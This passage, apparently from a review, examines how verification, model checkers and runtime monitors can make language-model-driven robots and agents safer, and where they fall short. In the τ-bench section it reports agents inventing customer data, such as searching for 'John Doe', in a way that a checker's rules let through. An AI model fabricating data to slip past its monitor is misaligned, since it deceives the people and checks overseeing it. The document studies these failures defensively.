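In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models' translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning that the formal version described the same problem as the original text. GPT-4o, with no extra training, got only 24.8% right. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that the researchers had trained further on this task, got 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues report these two scores as a range.

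Each model received a description of a problem and a file defining the possible actions, and had to write the starting situation and the goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve. In about 70% of cases, GPT-4o wrote a solvable problem that was different from the one in the text.

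Comparing two formal descriptions is hard because different descriptions can specify the same goal. If there are only two blocks, "block 1 is on block 2" is the same goal as "block 1 is on block 2, and block 2 is on the table", because block 2 must be on the table. With three blocks the goals differ, since block 2 could be on block 3. Zuo and colleagues therefore add to each description every fact that must be true whenever its goal is met, and then test whether the two completed descriptions match. They prove that this test is correct.

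Even so, GPT-4o probably misunderstood the text less often than the 24.8% figure suggests. Many errors came from models assigning types to objects when the file they were given didn't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. The models also date from 2024, and the task was to state toy planning problems, not safety rules. However, with the type errors set aside, the models did worse on kinds of problems that are rarer in published examples, and a warehouse's own rules would be rarer still.

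Newer results are better but measure something else. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested small models on 1,000 problems from 13 areas, such as logistics and air travel. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, further training raised the share of valid descriptions that were solvable from 9.7% to 80.1%. After that training, the result led to much the same plan as the correct description in about 80% of all cases. But a program had generated the English texts from the PDDL files using fixed templates, so they were more regular than what a shift supervisor would write.

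This system also sends the planning program's error messages back to the language model, which then repairs its description. If the model leaves out the road between two depots, the planner can't find a route, and its error message points to the missing road. But leaving out a safety condition usually makes a problem easier to solve. If the model leaves out the forklift, the planner finds a route straight through the bay and reports no error.

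For a set of rules, small error rates add up. If each of ten rules has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The table gives the same calculation for larger sets. The last row uses the number of rules that He and colleagues wrote for their three groups of office and customer-service tasks.

| Number of rules | Each right 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
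|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 98 | 0.7% | 37% | 91% |

Translation errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that mistranslates "until" once will probably do so again. If each of ten rules has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors coincide. Someone therefore has to review the rules. A simple test is to run each formula on a few plans that people have already judged. The faulty formula above would fail this test on the plan to enter first and ask later.

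### When the forklift is not parked

Even when the formula is right, a checked output can be unsafe if the information is false. For example, the robot might request the forklift's status and receive "parked" just after the driver has climbed back in.

| Robot's step | Checker's state | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Go to corridor | Unconfirmed | Parked |
| Confirm parked | Confirmed | Starting to move |
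| Enter bay | Confirmed | Crossing the bay |

The checker has made no mistake. The trouble is that the warehouse needs more than the checker can establish:

- Checked: the robot enters only after a "parked" report.
- Assumed: a forklift reported as parked stays still until the robot has left.
- Wanted: the robot is never in the bay with a moving forklift.

The assumption can fail if the report is old, since a forklift accelerating from rest at 1 metre per second squared covers 2 metres in two seconds. It can also fail if the switch that detects the parking brake is stuck, or if there is a second forklift that has no transmitter.

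A model checker can show how much depends on this assumption. If the environment model allows the forklift to move after a "parked" report, the checker will return this sequence as a counterexample. The engineers could remove the counterexample by adding a line to the model stating that parked forklifts don't move, but the forklift could still hit the robot. It would be better to change the bay, for instance by fitting a door that opens only while the forklift's key is in a lock beside it.

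### Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

Some critics of formal verification as a route to AI safety generalise from cases like this one. They argue that a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion about the physical world needs some premises about the physical world, and nobody can prove those, because they rest on approximate models of physics, biology or human behaviour and on incomplete measurements. On this view, engineers can estimate how often a physical system will fail, but they can't prove that it won't. The critics add that the worst dangers from AI involve human bodies and minds, which are the hardest things to model.

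Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, gave his personal views in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, and he sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them.

One paper Hatfield-Dodds criticizes is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, the specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent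 the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't. He still supports using formal verification alongside other methods.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection by defining its goal as a proof that is explicitly relative to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible. The assumptions are at least written down, so others can examine and test them.

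A world model can also be useful without being exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. The outdoor robot's environment model, for example, allowed any fact to change at any moment. But if the warehouse's model allowed the forklift to move at full speed in any direction at any time, the robot might never be permitted to enter the bay without a barrier or a locked door.

Moving the problem can itself be progress if the new problem is easier. If the checker is sound and nothing bypasses it, the robot can break the rule only when at least one assumption fails. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the assumptions' failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent:

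P(violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Suppose that, on each entry to the bay, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the forklift's status is wrong, a 1 in 50,000 chance that a sensor misses a person, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the brakes are weaker than assumed. These probabilities add up to 0.00013, so with 50 entries a day there would be at most one violation every 154 days on average. This bound doesn't guarantee safety, but it shows that the forklift's status is the first thing to improve, because it contributes most of the risk. The bound also holds only if the engineers have thought of every assumption.

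The calculation works because a warehouse can measure these rates. Hatfield-Dodds gives an example where nobody could measure such rates, a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines be required to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. This would require a model of what any sequence might do in a human body, which he considers wildly beyond current science.

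A machine could avoid this difficulty by following a narrower rule, such as refusing every sequence that matches a list of known pathogens. Checking this takes no model of the human body. The rule would miss a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list, just as the loading-bay rule doesn't stop a robot from dropping a crate on someone's foot. The critics' argument is therefore very strong against a promise that nobody will be harmed, but much weaker against a narrow rule that depends on a few things engineers can measure.

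### When another language model does the checking

People who can't write temporal logic might want a language model to write the rules and another to review them. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, built such a system for farm robots. A farmer describes a mission in ordinary language, and no human checks anything after that. The system works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, turns the request into a plan.
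2. Claude Sonnet 4 also turns the request into a temporal-logic formula, without seeing the plan.
3. The software compares the number of tasks in the plan and in the formula, and asks for another attempt if they differ.
4. A program called Spot generates some example sequences of events that satisfy the formula.
5. GPT-5 compares these examples with the farmer's request and accepts or rejects the formula.
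6. The model checker SPIN tests whether the plan satisfies the formula.

The system rewrites the formula if GPT-5 rejects the examples, and rewrites the plan if SPIN finds a violation. It allows ten retries per mission in total.

SPIN's check is formal and doesn't rely on a language model, but it can only show that the plan agrees with the formula, and the same model wrote both. Although keeping the two tasks apart stops one answer from influencing the other, the model could still misread the same sentence in the same way both times.

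For example, one request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean one reading at each tree, two readings at each, or two readings taken between them. If Claude chose the same wrong meaning for the plan and the formula, SPIN would report that they matched. Suppose Claude gets the plan wrong for 10% of requests and the formula wrong for 10%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 1% of requests, and a wrong plan would pass only if the two errors also agreed. If both errors tended to occur on the same requests, both could be wrong for up to 10%.

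GPT-5 is a more independent reviewer, because it comes from a different company and isn't given the plan. In the case of the two trees, it rejected the first formula, and Claude then corrected the formula. However, GPT-5 receives only examples that the formula allows. The faulty forklift formula allows the robot to confirm before or after entering. If all the examples happened to show the robot confirming first, they wouldn't reveal the error. Adding examples that the formula forbids, or deliberately searching for unacceptable ones that it allows, would strengthen the review.

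Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each, in simulation.

| Type of request | Successful runs | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording, such as "less than 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Vague wording, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Requests from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The checks were useful, since the system resolved 10 of the 16 conflicts by itself. But the results don't separate runs in which the system gave up from runs in which it approved a wrong mission, and the number of wrong approvals matters most for a checker.

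One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the resulting plan would still have taken the robot over the boundary, to what the researchers call a potentially dangerous position. This seems to be one of the farmers' missions that the table counts as successful in all five runs. There was no conflict to detect because the plan matched the formula and the formula matched the request.

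The system's formulas also leave out the operator G, "always", because the researchers wanted rules that a finite mission can fulfil. Such formulas work well for specifying what the robot must do, but an open-ended rule such as "never leave the field" needs G. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need general constraints that apply to every mission. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught this error by comparing the planned route with the field's boundary, without using a language model a third time.

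### When blocking leaves little useful work

A robot that never moves breaks no rules, so counting violations isn't enough to judge a checker. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the system completes correctly without breaking a rule:

safe success rate = tasks completed without a violation / all tasks

The unsafe success rate is the share that it completes correctly but with at least one violation. Together they make up the ordinary success rate. Here is an invented example with 100 deliveries:

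| Version | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Blocks every violation, robot then gives up | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Blocks every violation, robot finds a safe way half the time | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Blocks every violation and also 15 safe deliveries | 55 | 0 | 45 |

In the second row, the ordinary success rate falls from 90% to 70% because the checker blocks only deliveries that would have been made unsafely. In the last row, some safe work is lost to false alarms.

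*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to change airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer while following the company's rules. Three versions of the agent, each run with two fairly small language models, handled 165 tasks three times each, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

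The simplest version carries out every tool call the model proposes. In the other two, the same model also plans each step and reviews each proposed action, and it can send an action back for revision. Only the last version includes a separate set of safety rules in the reviewer's instructions. The table compares the simplest and last versions. Each cell gives the ordinary success rate, then the safe success rate.

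| Model and tasks | No checker | Checker with safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that checkers rejected up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. That rate was just as low or lower without a checker, and the ordinary success rate never changed by more than 4 percentage points, so the table doesn't show that blocking destroyed the agents' useful work. Most unsafe tasks still went through. If the checkers had stopped nearly all the violations, the unsafe successes would have disappeared and the ordinary success rate would have dropped almost to zero.

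The 94% is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the checker rejected for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks. But in their audit, the researchers reported invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of this model's conversations on those tasks. In one, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and opened an account.

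Such cases could get past the checker because its instructions require it to approve every search for a customer's identity, since the agent needs those searches to find out who the customer is. A search for an invented name would therefore pass. The 94% figure probably doesn't include most of these inventions, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the audit.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent identities because the checker has stopped them from proceeding honestly. That may happen, but the "John Doe" conversation comes from the version with no checker. As a simple remedy, Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result, but they haven't tested it.

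The results show that these models were bad at recovering from a rejection. In one case, the checker stopped an agent from changing a flight before identifying the customer, and the agent then asked for the passport number and finished the job properly. More often the task failed, but tasks usually failed even without a rejection. Among conversations with no technical error, the agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a rejection and 21.3% of those without one. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the versions with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

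There are several reasons not to apply these figures to robots. Both models failed at least 70% of the tasks even without a checker, so the checker had little useful work to disrupt. The checker was a language model judging text, whereas a robot's monitor can be a program that compares measured distances. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked conversations and hardly affected the results, but engineers should not let a robot act on a rejected proposal.

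A problem like the invented identities could also occur in the warehouse. A language model could write "forklift confirmed parked" into the message log without having asked, so the software should accept that confirmation only from the forklift's transmitter.

Other studies report that agents can follow rules and still complete most of their tasks. With expert-checked rules, the household robots in the Safety Chip tests completed 98% of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the language model towards a permitted tool call while the model is writing it, instead of rejecting the finished call. With GPT-5, the share of conversations that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard, the monitor that reduced household agents' unsafe actions by 65%, predicts violations from records of earlier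 runs, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The studies used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the systems.

### How the 2026 review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and graded the evidence for nine main claims. They adapted GRADE, a method from medicine that rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Each claim started at high and lost one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weak study design, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

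Seven of the nine claims have very low certainty, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the 24.8% and 34.2% figures for translations, the claim that checking lowers the safe success rate, and favourable results such as full compliance with rules enforced at runtime. The remaining two claims have moderate certainty. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark. The other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time, though these formulas may still be wrong.

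A very low grade doesn't mean a claim is false. Most of these claims rest on a single study, and nobody has repeated the τ-bench experiment. The τ-bench claim also has a problem of its own, because safe success rates in the original study didn't fall when the researchers added a checker.

The review may also have missed relevant work. One person selected the studies, and when the team repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38. They also found 11 studies that the review had left out but three reviewers agreed were eligible. Ten of those had been available at the time of the first search. The reviewers agreed well on which studies to include, so the weak point was finding them.

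## Which parts of a safety-critical system suit which approach?

Engineers can choose a different approach for each part of a machine. The warehouse robot might use a language model to write its plans, a small neural network to set its speed and ordinary code to apply the brakes. Proving a property of the language model is impractical, but proving a property of the small network may take only seconds. The table compares the two approaches for a single component.

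| | Direct verification | Output checking |
|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Every output of the component meets the specification | Every output that passes meets the specification |
| Inputs covered | All those in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried | Any input, because the check looks only at the output |
| When the answer arrives | Before the component goes into use | Each time the component produces an output |
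| What engineers must trust | The verifier, the description of the inputs, and the match between the analysed network and the deployed one | The checker, the information it receives, and the connections that keep outputs from bypassing it |
| Are the parameters needed? | Yes | No |
| What a model update invalidates | The proof | Nothing in the checker, though it may reject more outputs |
| What follows a "no" | Engineers retrain or replace the component | The machine needs something else to do |

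The last row often determines the choice. When a verifier finds a fault in a network, engineers can correct it before anyone relies on the network, but a checker rejects outputs while the machine is running. Output checking therefore suits components that the machine can do without for a while. Direct verification is most valuable for a component whose output has no acceptable substitute, provided the component is small enough.

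### Verifying a controller together with its machine

A network that controls a car's speed affects its own future inputs, because each command changes the speed and position that the network reads next. A proof that every single command is within limits doesn't show where a series of commands will take the car. Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the physical motion together:

1. Start with the set of all states the machine might be in.
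2. Compute bounds on the network's command for every state in the set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every state the machine could reach before the next command.
4. Compare these states with the specification, then repeat the process with them as the new starting set.

Errors in the bounds make this difficult because they feed back into the next step. Suppose a robot is 1 to 2 metres from its stopping mark, and once a second a network sets its speed (in metres per second) to half the remaining distance. The distance halves each second, so after two seconds it is 0.25 to 0.5 metres.

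Simple intervals give a much worse answer. The speed is between 0.5 and 1, so the distance seems to be between 0 and 1.5 metres after one second and between −0.75 and 1.5 after two, as if the robot could overshoot by 75 centimetres. The calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, although the network commands that speed only at the longest distance. Each step makes the interval 1.5 times as wide, while the true range halves.

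Verifiers reduce this error by expressing both the command and the motion in terms of the starting state, much as CROWN does inside a network. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the motion.

### The 2026 results for neural controllers

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for this kind of verification. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026, though not every tool attempted all 12 benchmarks. The table gives a selection.

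| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe gap for 5 seconds after the car in front slows | Proved by all four tools |
| Navigation, robust training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds | Proved by all four |
| Navigation, ordinary training | The same | Proved by two |
| Quadrotor | Climb to a set height and stay there, within 5 seconds | Proved by two, unsettled by one |
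| Airplane | Limit sideways drift and tilt for 2 seconds | Refuted by three |
| Cart and pole | Balance a pole precisely after 8 seconds | Proved by one, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 seconds | Unsettled |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the safe gap is the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds plus a fixed margin. The proofs took between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds and cover every combination of starting positions and speeds within the stated ranges.

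The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, took more work to verify. CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of six starting values to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves a trillionth of the original region.

No tool settled the docking benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance from its target. The starting states also leave little room for loose bounds, because the spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is about 0.403. JuliaReach proved the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

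The cart and pole are hard to verify partly because the network issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in 10 seconds. CORA proved the requirement after its developers cut the range of each of four starting values to 40% of its original size, leaving about 2.6% of the original region.

At least one tool settled every instance of the other ten benchmarks, though a collision-avoidance benchmark required a simplified model of the pilot. These networks are small even by the standards of neural network verification, with at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. The results were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. Closed-loop verification therefore works for some small controllers, but the competition provides no evidence that it will soon work for much larger ones.

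The way a controller is trained can make it faster to verify. In the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of nearby states. Engineers who plan to verify a controller should therefore consider verification when they choose its training method.

The proof also has to assume the right timing. The benchmark networks update their commands at fixed intervals, but immrax treats them as updating continuously. In a single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller met its requirement, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems. A real robot whose computer sometimes delivers commands late would differ from both.

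The longest of these proofs covers only 40 seconds, and JuliaReach produced it for the docking benchmark with the halved range of velocities. A verifier can give a longer guarantee if it can show that the machine always ends up back in the set of states it started from, because the same proof then applies each time the cycle repeats.

### Assigning methods to layers

A robot with a language model at the top can use both approaches. The times in this table are rough guides.

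| Layer | Job in the warehouse | How engineers can assure it | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turn a request into a plan | Check every plan against the rules | Seconds to minutes |
| Plan executor | Send out the steps of the checked plan | Use ordinary code and verify it | Less than a second |
| Motion controller | Steer and set the speed | Use closed-loop verification for a small network, or standard control theory for a conventional controller | About 0.1 seconds |
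| Monitor | Compare the predicted motion with the limits | Verify the code and establish its longest running time | About 0.1 seconds |
| Fallback controller | Stop the robot | Prove that it stops in time, and test the brakes | Immediate |

The plan executor should be ordinary code because a language model may depart from the checked plan, as happened in the tests of Soteria.

How much the plan check can do depends on what the language model produces. Li and colleagues describe a range of designs. At one end, the model picks one built-in skill at a time, so there is no complete plan to check in advance and more depends on the monitor. SayCan, an early system of this kind, combined the language model's score for each skill with an estimate of whether the skill could succeed from the current state. At the other end, the model writes a whole program that branches as it runs, and a model checker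 can examine every branch before the robot moves.

It also helps to limit the commands the language model can send to the layer below. Dai and colleagues' system models a truck with modes such as "idle" and "moving", and equations for its motion. The language model can start a move and supply the destination, but the truck's model determines how it travels and when it returns to "idle".

Engineers can combine the two approaches by using output checks to keep a verified component's inputs within the range its proof covers. Suppose they have proved that the robot's motion controller keeps it clear of the shelves for any target speed up to 1.5 metres per second. If a simple check rejects every plan with a higher target speed, the language model can't send the controller a speed that the proof doesn't cover.

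The monitor should also check that the physical state meets the proof's assumptions. The cruise-control proof, for example, assumes a starting gap of 79 to 100 metres. If another driver cuts in 30 metres ahead, the proof no longer applies and a different controller has to take over.

### A ground robot

The warehouse robot is the easiest case because it can usually stop. A mistake by the language model then causes only a delay, as long as the rules and the sensor data are right.

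But stopping isn't safe everywhere. If the forklift starts moving while the robot is in the loading bay, stopping in the forklift's path may cause the collision the fallback was meant to prevent. The robot needs a clear way out, or the bay needs a lock that keeps the forklift still until the robot has left. Engineers should therefore choose a fallback for each place and situation, and the monitor should check that the bay's fallback is available before the robot enters.

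### An aircraft

An aeroplane has to keep flying while it waits for a better plan. The simulated F-16s in the Black-Box Simplex tests could circle as a fallback, but a real aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low.

Suppose an aircraft has 50 minutes of fuel and is 30 minutes from the nearest suitable runway. A language model suggests flying around a storm, which would take the aircraft ten minutes farther from the runway. At the end of that detour, it would have 40 minutes of fuel and a 40-minute flight to the runway, leaving no reserve. A program can reject this route by subtracting the flight time to a runway from the remaining fuel at every point and checking that the required reserve is left. If the suggested route fails this check, the aircraft stays on the last route that passed.

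Collision avoidance has to work much faster and is a better candidate for a small, verified network. One of the 2026 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks, one at a time, to advise a pilot once a second to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for the next ten seconds.

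The full benchmark lets the pilot respond to each instruction with any of several accelerations. To simplify the problem, the tools assumed that the pilot always chose either the middle one or the least helpful one. CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results:

| Initial descent, in feet per second | Middle acceleration | Least helpful acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
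| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot, so a proof about the networks is only as reliable as its assumptions about how people respond. At 28.5, no advice could have met the requirement, because even the strongest climb the benchmark allows would leave the aircraft less than 100 feet above the other one after two seconds. (The two aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation here isn't a near collision.) The system would have to intervene earlier, just as a monitor has to switch to a fallback while there is still time for it to work.

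### A power grid

On a power grid, rejecting an action can do as much harm as allowing a bad one. Suppose two lines each carry 100 megawatts to a town, and each can safely carry 150. If one line fails, the other carries 200, and protective equipment disconnects it after ten minutes.

A language model proposes disconnecting 50 megawatts of customers, but its list includes a hospital. A checker with the rule "never disconnect a hospital" rejects the proposal. If nothing else happens, the second line shuts down after ten minutes and the whole town, including the hospital, loses power.

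The fallback therefore has to be an action, such as disconnecting a different 50 megawatts from a list engineers have prepared. They would need a list for each failure they want to cover. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs. Engineers can't cause these failures on a working grid to test the lists, but Li and colleagues note that a model of the equipment can replace a physical trial.

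The rules must also allow for cases where every option is bad. If every possible list included a hospital, a strict rule would reject them all and cause the blackout. A better rule would rank the harms and have the checker compare each proposal with the consequences of doing nothing.

The language model can contribute only as much as time allows. Successful runs of Dai and colleagues' planner with GPT-5 averaged 314 seconds, so two runs of that length wouldn't fit into ten minutes. The grid's software should start the prepared action at a fixed deadline, whether or not the language model has produced an acceptable plan.

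Direct verification has a clear advantage over checking outputs when a small neural network calculates a power grid's settings, as in one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks. If engineers can prove that all the network's settings respect the physical limits, the system never has to reject one for breaking them. The proof would also have to cover the grid with a line out of service, when operators would need it most.

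### What current rules and standards accept

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) states that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose. If people rely on an output for a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

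This principle covers tools that approved organisations use, so it doesn't exempt a language model that controls an aircraft. Both conditions are also hard to meet. Checking a plan against only the loading-bay rule wouldn't fully verify it, and a check against rules written by the same language model would hardly be independent.

EASA classifies AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 0 systems process information in the background. Level 1 systems assist people, for instance by suggesting a diversion to a pilot. Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

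Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is the latest final edition of its guidance and covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still described the document as a proposal in September.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, the proposal explicitly includes large language models and allows off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their function is. It is based on the premise that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, so it aims to define the conditions in which the system may operate and to manage the remaining uncertainty. For Level 3, it describes an independent oversight system that does the job of a watchful human, which is similar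 in purpose to a runtime monitor. The proposal is a concept paper and isn't binding law.

EASA's proposed regulations are narrower. In November 2025, EASA published a first set of detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that the agency plans to extend them to generative AI later.

EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them (Werner 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). A closed-loop proof might serve as evidence, but its developer would have to persuade the regulator of its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, add that American and European policies and verification methods for machine learning differ, so evidence prepared for one regulator may not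 satisfy the other.

Several standards bodies are working on the same questions. ELISA's workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), list ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles; ISO 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools; and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026. Two other documents are relevant to the layered design: ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance for aircraft, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI. Judging by their titles, none of these documents is specifically about language models.
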